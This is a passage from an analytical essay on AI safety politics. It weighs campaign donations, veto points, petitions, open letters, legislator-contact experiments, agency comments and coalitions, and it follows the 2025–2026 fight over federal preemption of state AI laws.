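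Neyman also did not estimate what Bores's rival, Micah Lasher, would do with the same seat. Lasher co-sponsored Bores's RAISE Act. *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, whose network was backing Bores, as saying that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

The next table keeps Neyman's other guesses and changes only how much of Bores's work Lasher would do.

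| Share of Bores's expected benefit that Lasher would also provide | Risk reduction from electing Bores | Risk reduction from a $3,500 gift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 12 million |
| Half | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 24 million |
| Three-quarters | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 48 million |
| Nine-tenths | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 120 million |

Nobody knows which row is right, but Bores's record suggests that a bill's author can contribute much more than a co-sponsor. In New York's legislature, a bill gets a vote only if the leaders of the two chambers allow it. Neyman says that technology lobbyists implicitly threatened to spend money against legislators who helped the RAISE Act, and that Bores used up much of his goodwill with the leadership to get the vote. Co-sponsoring a bill takes far less effort. But Lasher had been the governor's policy director, and a well-connected member who cares moderately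 about AI might achieve more than an expert with few allies.

*D* can also be negative for a supporter who wants something different from the candidate. One commenter on Neyman's post wanted governments to ban developing the most advanced AI. He noticed that Bores had talked about winning the AI race, and worried that Bores might be worse than the average Democrat on the question of a ban.

### Politicians who surprised their backers

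In 2026 the light-regulation network seemed to have backed a politician who then turned against it. In February, Leading the Future announced that it would spend $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor of Florida. Jacksonville Today (2026) reports that it gave $3 million to a pro-Donalds committee on 4 March. On 1 June, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026), Donalds said that "the states do need to lead" on AI rules. He also promised to look again at an AI Bill of Rights that the speaker of Florida's House had blocked.

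But *Byron Donalds Says Parents, Florida Should Lead Regulation of AI* (Bakich, 2026) reports that Donalds had said much the same on television in February, before the $3 million arrived, so this was hardly a sudden betrayal. His idea of state rules was also fairly modest. *Byron Donalds voices rare disagreement with Trump on AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) lists protections for minors, a greater say for parents, and control over the use of one's own name and likeness, but not audits of AI developers. Leading the Future also supports protecting children online, so its donors may object more to who would write these rules than to their content.

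Donalds may instead disappoint the other side. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) reports that he had endorsed a light federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires. The pro-regulation network still began advertising for him in July, and by mid-August each network had spent more than $2 million. Both claimed him as an ally. He won in November but doesn't take office until January, so he has no record as governor yet.

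He already had a large lead in the polls, so Δ*p* was close to zero for both networks. The spending makes sense mainly as a way to influence him once he won. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, told Insurance Journal that the two sides disagree about AI policy but "agree money gets you in the room". The CREDO experiment supports her claim about access, but it doesn't show whether access changes policy.

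Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was one of the light-regulation network's top beneficiaries. After the election he called for "federal guardrails" to make AI development careful and transparent, NDTV Profit reports. His backers also want a federal framework, and "guardrails" could mean strict audits or weak reporting rules, so his statement doesn't show that he disagrees with them. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of the network's support, stayed closer to its language and spoke of preserving American innovation. Both men risked little by making these statements, so a recorded vote on a bill with strict audits would be better evidence of where either stands.

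### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

A federal AI law normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Committee chairs and party leaders can also stop it by refusing to schedule a vote. Political scientists call each of these stages a veto point, and opponents can block a law by winning at any one of them.

Suppose a bill has to pass four veto points and has an independent 70 per cent chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Guaranteeing passage at one veto point would raise that chance by 10 points, to 34 per cent, while blocking the bill at one would lower it by 24 points, to zero. A close relationship with a single powerful official is therefore more useful to the bill's opponents than to its supporters.

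Legislators can vote the way their supporters want without the bill becoming law, as happened with California's SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Both chambers passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of how people used them. The following year, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener that focused on transparency.

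New York's RAISE Act survived, but in a weaker form. The version that the legislature passed in 2025, as Neyman describes it, applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model. They had to write and follow a safety plan, report safety incidents to the state, and hold back any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

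Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed lawmakers to accept changes before she signed the law in December. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the changes weakened the reporting requirements and reduced the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but supported the final one. It still campaigned against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

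Cases like these make it harder to judge an agent. A weak law may mean that a legislator didn't try, or that she tried and a governor overruled her. She can also vote for a popular bill that she privately dislikes if she expects someone else to stop it. Supporters who look only at the result may punish an ally who fought hard or reward one who did nothing.

Veto points don't always help those who want fewer rules. One did in Florida, where the AI Bill of Rights failed because House Speaker Daniel Perez preferred to leave AI to Washington, even though the governor wanted the bill. But after the election a new speaker, Sam Garrison, took over. CBS News' *Florida House Speaker warns of AI risks as Legislature opens* reports that he urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent and set up a committee on the subject. In Congress, the light-regulation network wants a new law to override state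 rules, which remain as long as Congress does nothing. That law also has to get past veto points, and CNBC notes that Republicans have tried and failed several times to pass one.

### How supporters can improve their odds

The best protection is to choose people with a track record, since the evidence from the House suggests that politicians mostly vote as they already wanted to. Actions that require sacrifice are more informative than speeches. Bores had used up years of goodwill on a bill that powerful companies opposed, and donors could learn more from that than from any questionnaire. But few candidates have such a record on AI, so a group that supports only those who do will have few races to choose from.

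For everyone else, supporters can ask for a public pledge. An outsider should be able to tell later whether the politician kept it, which is the test Thomson and colleagues used. "I will vote against any bill that overrides state AI laws without requiring outside audits" passes this test, while "I support federal guardrails" doesn't, because almost any vote would fit it. A supporter of lighter rules could ask for the reverse. Making the pledge public also matters, because Donalds's private answers could conflict with his speeches partly because voters had no chance to compare them.

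Scorecards make pledges easier to enforce, because a voter can check one number instead of looking up hundreds of votes. The group that writes the scorecard does the monitoring for everyone, which reduces the free-rider problem. But it also decides which votes count, a choice that Lee and colleagues call necessarily arbitrary. A score based on final votes leaves out what happens in committee and gives the author of a bill the same credit as a reluctant supporter. A scorecard on AI safety would be more useful if it gave credit for writing amendments, asking for hearings and getting bills to a vote.

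A legislator who expects a group to donate in every election has something to lose by ignoring it. Reputation makes promises believable in the same way in Alesina's model. The studies of donations and votes in Congress give little reason to expect much from repeated giving. If repeated giving does influence obscure technical clauses, it helps an industry lobby as much as a safety group.

Supporters can also pay to train people who go on to work for legislators. A staff member who understands AI can explain why a clause matters, and she attends negotiations that outsiders never see. But she works for the legislator and can't make him fight for something he doesn't care about.

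Neyman made what he called a wild guess that each additional career in AI governance would cost between $500,000 and $1 million. He estimated that raising Bores's chances by one percentage point cost $85,000, and 100 times that amount, $8.5 million, could create about ten such careers. He thought ten careers would be worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress, but perhaps more than a tenth as much. This comparison also leaves out what Bores's rival would do in office. If Lasher would do three-quarters of what Bores would have done, electing Bores was worth only a quarter as much as Neyman assumed, and the ten careers might have been a better use of the money.

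## Do petitions, open letters and calls to legislators work?

People can try to influence officials they did not help elect. They can sign a petition or an open letter, call a legislator's office, ask for a meeting, or comment on a rule that an agency is considering. These all cost far less than a campaign donation, and people can do them without waiting for an election, but officials can ignore most of them.

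The simplest reason to sign or call is to tell an official what her constituents want. She can already learn from polls that most Americans favour caution about AI, but polls seldom show how many people in her district care enough to act. According to *Exploiting Information Power*, a textbook chapter on lobbying, citizens are really telling a legislator about the issue's salience, meaning that they care about it and are watching what she does.

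Signatures also show sympathisers that others share their views. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explained why people who want to act together need common knowledge: everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose an engineer would oppose a military contract if enough of her colleagues did. She may have heard about their doubts without knowing whether they have heard about hers. She may therefore expect them to stay silent, and stay silent too. A public letter signed by all of them removes this uncertainty, while a confidential staff survey would not.

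Finally, a letter gives journalists and allies something to cite. A legislator may worry about sounding foolish if she says that AI might kill huge numbers of people. Saying it is less risky when she can point to hundreds of scientists who have said the same, even if none of them lives in her district.

### Why cheap messages carry little weight

Suppose 1,000 people in a district care intensely about AI rules and another 50,000 mildly favour them. If writing to the legislator takes an hour, probably only the first group will do it, so 1,000 letters are good evidence of 1,000 committed people. If it takes one click, all 1,000 messages could come from mild supporters who will soon forget the issue. This illustrates what the textbook calls the Pain Principle, that an action is convincing when only people who really care would bother to take it.

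Email has weakened this test. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that 10,000 emails now cost an organisation about as much to produce as 100, so legislators' inboxes have filled with duplicates and their staff have had to find new ways to read them. Language models will probably make this worse, because they can word each message differently at almost no cost.

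Some campaigns have tried to disguise how little effort their supporters made. In the 1990s, the lobbying firm Bonner & Associates faxed people letters of support and asked them to sign inside a box. It then scanned the signatures onto a petition, so that it looked as if someone had collected them door to door. Congressional offices sometimes telephone a random sample of letter-writers to find out what they actually think.

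Congressional staff say they give more weight to messages that take more effort. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence by a supporter of AI safety and animal welfare campaigns, cites a survey in which senior staff ranked visits from constituents above personal letters, lobbyists and form letters, in that order. Most said even form letters had some influence. But staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters more than to lobbyists.

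Some experimental evidence suggests that constituents get more access to legislators. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes a study in which the political scientist Michelle Chin and her colleagues asked 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff to fill a mock diary from a list of requests. Constituents were significantly more likely to get an appointment, while a link to a political action committee made no clear difference. A signature therefore loses some of its value without an address, because a legislator can't tell whether the signer votes in her district.

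The sender's apparent race can also affect whether legislators reply. In another experiment that Magee reports, state legislators received 4,859 emails asking for help registering to vote. They answered 60.5 per cent of those signed Jake Mueller and 55.3 per cent of those signed DeShawn Jackson.

An unexpected messenger can be more persuasive than a constituent. A sceptical legislator learns more when a software company that has always fought regulation endorses an audit requirement than when another safety group does. Similarly, a long-standing advocate of strict rules who calls a bill unworkable gives the bill's supporters reason to re-examine it.

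### Experiments on legislators

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the first of two randomised trials of messages to legislators. He worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. The coalition's supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators. These legislators received only about three emails each, yet they were about 20 percentage points more likely than the others to side with the coalition on two key votes.

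Three emails seem less trivial given that a New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. Magee says the experiment involved 120 legislators. If Bergan split them evenly, and about half would have supported the bill anyway, a simple comparison could not distinguish an effect of 2 percentage points from one of 38.

The emails had no effect on procedural votes, which can stop an AI bill.

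*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) describes the second trial, which took place in Michigan in 2011. A coalition wanted a law requiring schools to have policies against bullying. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, read them a short script about the bill, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office for free. Legislators in three randomly chosen groups were supposed to receive 22, 33 or 65 of these calls over two weeks, while the remaining legislators received none. Legislators in the groups assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

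The result is hard to reconcile with the Pain Principle, since the callers made almost no effort. The firm found them, told them what the bill did and placed the call. Perhaps the legislators didn't realise this. Or perhaps the calls worked by drawing their attention to a bill they would otherwise have thought little about, in which case the callers' effort hardly mattered.

The number of calls made no clear difference. Legislators who were meant to get 65 calls were, if anything, slightly less responsive than those who were meant to get 22, though the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that a handful of calls is enough, which would mean that later calls add little.

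Bergan warned that the effect would presumably be smaller on a better-known or more partisan issue. The parties had no clear positions on school bullying, and newspapers had written little about it. A state bill on AI audits might have looked similar a few years ago, but a bill that two national super PACs are fighting over does not.

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether learning constituents' opinions changes how legislators vote. Before a special session in New Mexico in the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

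Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed Butler and Nickerson's data and found signs that legislators had shared the survey results with one another. If a legislator who received a survey report tells a colleague who didn't, both may change their votes. This shrinks the difference between the two groups even though the reports had more influence. Allowing for this, Coppock estimated that the total effect was about twice as large as originally reported.

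The New Mexico method could help either side of the AI debate, since it moves legislators towards whatever their districts want. Judging by national polls, it would probably help supporters of stricter rules more often. But legislators might discount a survey paid for by a campaign group, and the wording of a question about AI can change the answer a lot.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) ran four field experiments in two state legislatures and found no effect of professional lobbying on legislators' positions. Lobbyists may have done worse than constituents because constituents can offer a legislator their vote. But the experiments involved only three lobbyists, who met each legislator once or twice, and lobbyists say their influence comes from relationships built over years.

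### What is one message worth?

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two Bergan trials to estimate how many messages it takes to change the result of a vote. Its model starts with smaller effects than the trials found and combines them with data on how often a small shift in votes would have changed the result. The middle estimate for Michigan's legislature is 17,000 messages. For Congress, after adjusting for population and for the greater attention that federal bills receive, it is 2.2 million, with a range from 810,000 to 17 million. At the middle estimate, changing the result of a vote in Congress costs $58 million, most of which is the value of the senders' time.

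In the earlier estimates for voting, an AI law worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans made a vote in a primary worth between $6 and $630 to the public. If changing one congressional vote decided whether the same law passed, a single message would be worth about $15,000, or $2,000 at the pessimistic end of the model's range.

The model implies that an email does much more good than a vote in a close primary, which would be surprising, and it may overstate the effect for several reasons. A federal bill has to get through several veto points, so winning one vote may achieve nothing. The model also divides the effect equally among all the messages, while the Michigan trial suggests that the first few had most of the effect. Members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so almost no message to them is among the first few. In both trials, one side organised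 nearly all the messages. If AI companies' customers start calling as well, the two campaigns may cancel each other out.

The evidence is weak, and many readers will disagree with the assumptions, but the comparison between legislatures holds despite these doubts. A supporter with an hour to spare should probably spend it writing to her own representative about a state bill that few other people have written about.

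### How petitions gain support

Most petitions attract few signatures. Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Helen Margetts tracked about 20,000 petitions on the UK government's website over 18 months. More than 99 per cent failed to get the 10,000 signatures needed for an official reply. Only 0.1 per cent reached 100,000, the threshold for a possible debate in Parliament.

The researchers found that a petition's ability to attract new signers collapsed within about ten hours of its launch, and that its outcome was virtually settled after 24 hours. An earlier study by the same three researchers found that the number of signatures on the first day helped predict the final total.

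Early signatures don't necessarily cause the later ones. A petition on a popular subject, or one whose organiser has a large mailing list, will do well both on the first day and afterwards. Magee reports an experiment that separates the two explanations. Researchers randomly varied whether each of 400 Change.org petitions displayed 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Petitions that displayed more signatures attracted more new ones, but the effect was modest, so an organiser's preparation probably matters more than momentum.

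A failed petition can also do harm by making weak support common knowledge. If a petition for AI audits stops at 40 names, everyone who visits the page learns that hardly anyone signed. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing only when they have enough. Some of the best-known AI letters already had hundreds of signatures when they appeared.

The way organisers describe a danger may also affect how many people sign. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline sent emails about climate change to 101,451 people. Adding a paragraph about threats to the reader's health or food supply made readers more concerned about the climate but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13 to 15 per cent. In a later experiment, people who read about the health benefits of clean energy signed more often than those who got a standard message. Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI,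 but groups that warn of extinction have good reason to test their message before they send it to their whole list.

### The AI letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the most famous open letter on AI, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer.

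In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Signing was easy because it didn't commit them to any specific action.

Even so, their names gave readers who distrusted safety campaigners some reason to take notice, because companies rarely announce that their own industry might kill everyone. Critics pointed out that a company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and that large firms may welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Other critics of both letters thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

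The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went further than its first letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The number of signatories later passed 100,000, but no major government adopted a ban.

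A letter is harder to dismiss as partisan when its signers agree on almost nothing else. A member of Congress learns much less from the 100,000 names. Even if every signer were American, an average House district of 760,000 people would have only about 230 of them, and the member can't easily tell who they are. Phone calls from twenty of them might well make a bigger impression.

*Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, had far fewer signatures but from people much closer to the technology. More than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and they may have more to lose by speaking. But if they signed knowing that their employer agreed, they risked little, and each name is weaker evidence of strong feeling than it would be on a letter the company opposed. The endorsements are informative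 for a different reason, since a company that supports a slower pace in public gives others something to hold it to. (How employees can put pressure on an unwilling employer is a separate question, discussed later.)

If either company slows down, the letter may not be the reason. A company might endorse a letter because it already planned to do what the letter says. It might also slow down because of an accident, a new law or a shortage of computing power.

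Claims about the 2023 letters have the same problem. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, before the statement was released, and their published account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. The release of ChatGPT the previous November had also alarmed scientists and governments, and it might have led to both the letters and the summit.

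Citations by officials are better evidence of a letter's influence. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act referred to the pause letter when they called for a summit of world leaders, although they found some of its claims alarmist. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address. It is much harder to establish whether the letters changed these politicians' decisions, because there is no otherwise identical government that never saw the letters to compare with.

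### Briefing legislators in person

Some advocates think the main obstacle is that officials have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 key policymakers have never had one. Its author heads a think tank that holds such conversations, and admits to having a stake in the argument.

Companies get more meetings with officials. The article cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

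Forty current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed loss of control over AI or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). By the article's count, this number has doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023. But these members make up only 7 per cent of Congress, and the article counts only about three who push for safety even to their own disadvantage. News about AI may also have contributed more to the growth than briefings did.

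The largest test of this approach outside the United States is in Britain. ControlAI, a London non-profit, wrote to parliamentarians, many of whom had no previous interest in the subject, to ask for a meeting. Its staff explained why some scientists and company heads fear that AI could cause human extinction, answered questions, and then asked the politician to sign a public statement. The statement said that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security, and urged the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. ControlAI's website also helps members of the public write to their representatives, either in their own words or with a form letter.

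By May 2025 the group had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and by that December more than 100 had signed. The signatories came from several parties and included members of the House of Lords and a former defence secretary. This is an impressive number for a small organisation that began with unsolicited emails. The campaign also uses common knowledge, because a cautious MP can see which colleagues have already signed.

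The law has not changed. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but by September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create them. The signatories are a small minority of the Commons and Lords combined, and many have no say over what the government puts before Parliament. They also risked little by signing, since they were asking ministers to keep an existing promise.

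We also can't tell how many minds the meetings changed. Politicians who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk are probably more receptive than those who decline, and some might have signed after reading only a one-page letter. ControlAI or a similar group could find out by briefing a random half of a list of legislators, then comparing the two halves' speeches, questions and votes before briefing the rest. Bergan's trials used the same basic design, and it would cost little more than the meetings.

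The think-tank head doesn't expect much from any single meeting. Political scientists have found that even the most effective known kind of ten-minute doorstep conversation changes people's attitudes only slightly, and a minister's aide has 20 other priorities. The article therefore recommends repeating the message through several independent people. This advice is plausible and fits the experiments in which lobbyists achieved nothing in one or two meetings, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because an advocate can always respond to a failed briefing by saying that the official needed one more.

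### Commenting on proposed rules

Agencies have to read public comments more carefully than legislators have to read petitions. To make a binding rule, a US federal agency normally has to publish a draft, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final version. An agency that ignores a serious objection may have to defend itself in court. Agencies also ask for advice through requests for information, which need not lead to a rule.

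The content of comments seems to matter more than their number. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that mass-comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

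Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals related to AI, each of which had led to some response from the agency, such as guidance or a report. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates from organised campaigns and unusable files. They then counted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

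Businesses sent more comments than any other group, but in comments of the same length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited about two-thirds more sources than companies themselves. Individuals cited the fewest sources.

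So a safety group with few members can submit a public comment as substantial as a large company's. It is less clear whether this influences agencies, because the study measured what commenters sent, not what agencies did with it. Research on other subjects has found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. A company that submits a thin comment can also make its case in private meetings, in the press and in testimony to Congress.

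Even a comment that an agency cites may not change the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. The study argues that agencies often cite comments they reject to show a court that they considered them.

Many organisations that comment on AI never mention the risks that most worry safety advocates. The think-tank article searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. The term "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, while 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one used the word "takeover". A word search will miss some submissions that describe the same danger differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. A well-sourced comment about losing control of AI systems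 would at least have given officials information that almost none of the others contained.

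## What does a coalition gain, and what does it give up?

Few of the organisations that write to officials about AI mention losing control of it, so safety advocates are unlikely to win a majority in Congress on their own. They need allies who worry about other things, such as jobs, children or electricity bills. Supporters of lighter rules need allies too, because few voters will turn out to defend a large technology company.

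Allies are most useful when they reach different politicians. Suppose a safety group can win over 30 senators and a labour union can win over 35. If the union's 35 include all 30 of the safety group's, the coalition has 35 votes. If only five senators overlap, it has 60, enough to end debate on a bill. So a safety group may gain more from allying with a union or a church than with a second safety group.

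Unlikely partners also add credibility to a coalition, as they do to an open letter. Allies can divide the work. A union has money and branches across the country, parents can tell a committee what a chatbot said to their child, and AI researchers can spot a loophole in a definition.

In return, each partner has to support things it would not have asked for. Legislators do this openly when they trade votes, which political scientists call logrolling. Suppose a third of legislators care intensely about auditing AI models, another third care intensely about protecting children from chatbots, and each group mildly dislikes the other's bill. Each bill would fail on its own, but both pass if the two groups trade votes. The trade may hurt people outside it. In 1959 Gordon Tullock imagined a township of 100 farmers voting on repairs to local roads. Any 51 of them can agree to mend their own roads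 at everyone's expense, so the township spends more on roads than it should.

Coalition partners don't have to talk to each other. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both gained from laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers had no legal competition for the day. A politician could vote for the law, citing the Baptists' reasons while accepting the bootleggers' money. Each side in the AI debate accuses the other of using public-spirited arguments to serve commercial interests. Critics of safety rules say that large AI companies support them to burden smaller rivals, while critics of the light-regulation network say that it talks about startups but represents some of the richest investors in the country.

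In a looser kind of alliance, people use one word for the different things they value, and so appear to agree that it matters. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this a conflationary alliance in 2023, after asking about 30 people what they meant by "consciousness" and getting more than a dozen different answers. "AI safety" can work the same way. It can mean that chatbots don't harm children, that hiring software doesn't discriminate, or that no model escapes its developer's control, and people who hold any of these views can sign a petition for safe AI. In a logroll, each side knows what the other wants and can check that it got its own share of the deal. Members of a conflationary alliance may discover their disagreement only when somebody drafts a bill, and a legislator can meet the demand for safe AI by choosing the meaning that requires the least.

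Even when partners understand each other, the only demand they all support may be a weak one. They also compete for credit because each needs victories to show its donors, which gives them a reason to run noisy campaigns when quiet work would achieve more. A partner may also leave as soon as it gets what it wanted.

### Do diverse coalitions win more often?

In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz examined more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different kinds of interest. The number of supporters and the size of their campaign contributions had no similar effect. Lorenz argued that committee leaders want to spend their limited time on bills that can pass, and that diverse support is a sign that a bill can pass.

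But a bill may attract diverse supporters because it is easy to pass, in which case their support did little to help it. And getting a committee's attention is only an early step towards a law.

Wiebke Marie Junk, in *When Diversity Works* (2019), studied lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Coalitions of similar groups tended to do better on issues with low salience, but diverse coalitions overtook them as salience rose. If the same is true in the United States, safety groups should want unlikely allies for a televised fight over whether states may regulate AI. They may do better with a few like-minded experts when a committee is deciding who licenses auditors, since few voters will follow that decision.

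Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examined organisations that lobby for low-income Americans, including during the welfare reforms of the 1990s. She argued that groups with little money can gain influence by working with partners unlike themselves. Many small safety groups are in that position, though a network that can spend $15 million on one primary is not. A safety group cannot predict from any of these studies how much of its own demand will survive the alliance.

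### The fight over state AI laws

AI safety groups have faced this choice mainly over preemption. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative free-market group, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "strangle innovation & crush startups", in a statement reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI* provision.

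The people and groups who opposed the moratorium had little else in common. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, and unions and child safety groups opposed it too. They did not have to agree on what an AI law should contain. A union that wanted rules on automated firing and a conservative who wanted Washington to leave states alone could both ask a senator to vote against it.

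The coalition nearly lost an important ally in Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect children online and keep her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. Ted Cruz, who was steering the moratorium through the Senate, offered exemptions for such laws and cut the ban to five years. Blackburn accepted, then withdrew from the deal a day later after child safety groups and populist conservatives objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost, so the count greatly overstates how many senators disliked the idea.

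Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* reports that supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defence bill and failed again. President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes EPIC's director, Alan Butler, who replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

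Two members of the House then proposed a trade. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and wanted a single national standard. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted stronger oversight of the companies that build the most advanced models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trahan came to support a joint bill because of Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

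They released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model (one of the most advanced). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months, and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the draft would freeze state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

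The argument was mostly about how many state laws that phrase would cover. Bullock, who researches AI law and describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thought most of the safety community would support or at least tolerate a bill that replaced only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But he expected courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to do. By the same reasoning, a state law about what chatbots may say to children could be overridden if a company could obey it only by training its model differently. Bullock was almost sure that the freeze would also override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

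Most of the groups that had beaten the moratorium opposed the draft. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, calling any attempt to tie states' hands "not acceptable". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics. The Democrats leading their party's House commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter against the freeze from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports another from groups in Trahan's own state, including Common Cause and the Disability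 Law Center.

Safety groups also objected to preemption. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who co-leads the pro-regulation network and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had started advertising in Massachusetts earlier that week, before the sponsors released their draft.

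The sponsors introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists three areas where states could not impose new duties on AI developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people use AI. The commerce secretary would gain the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

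The bill would do little to give big companies the protection from small rivals that a bootlegger would want. Its annual audits would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need continuous outside assessment.

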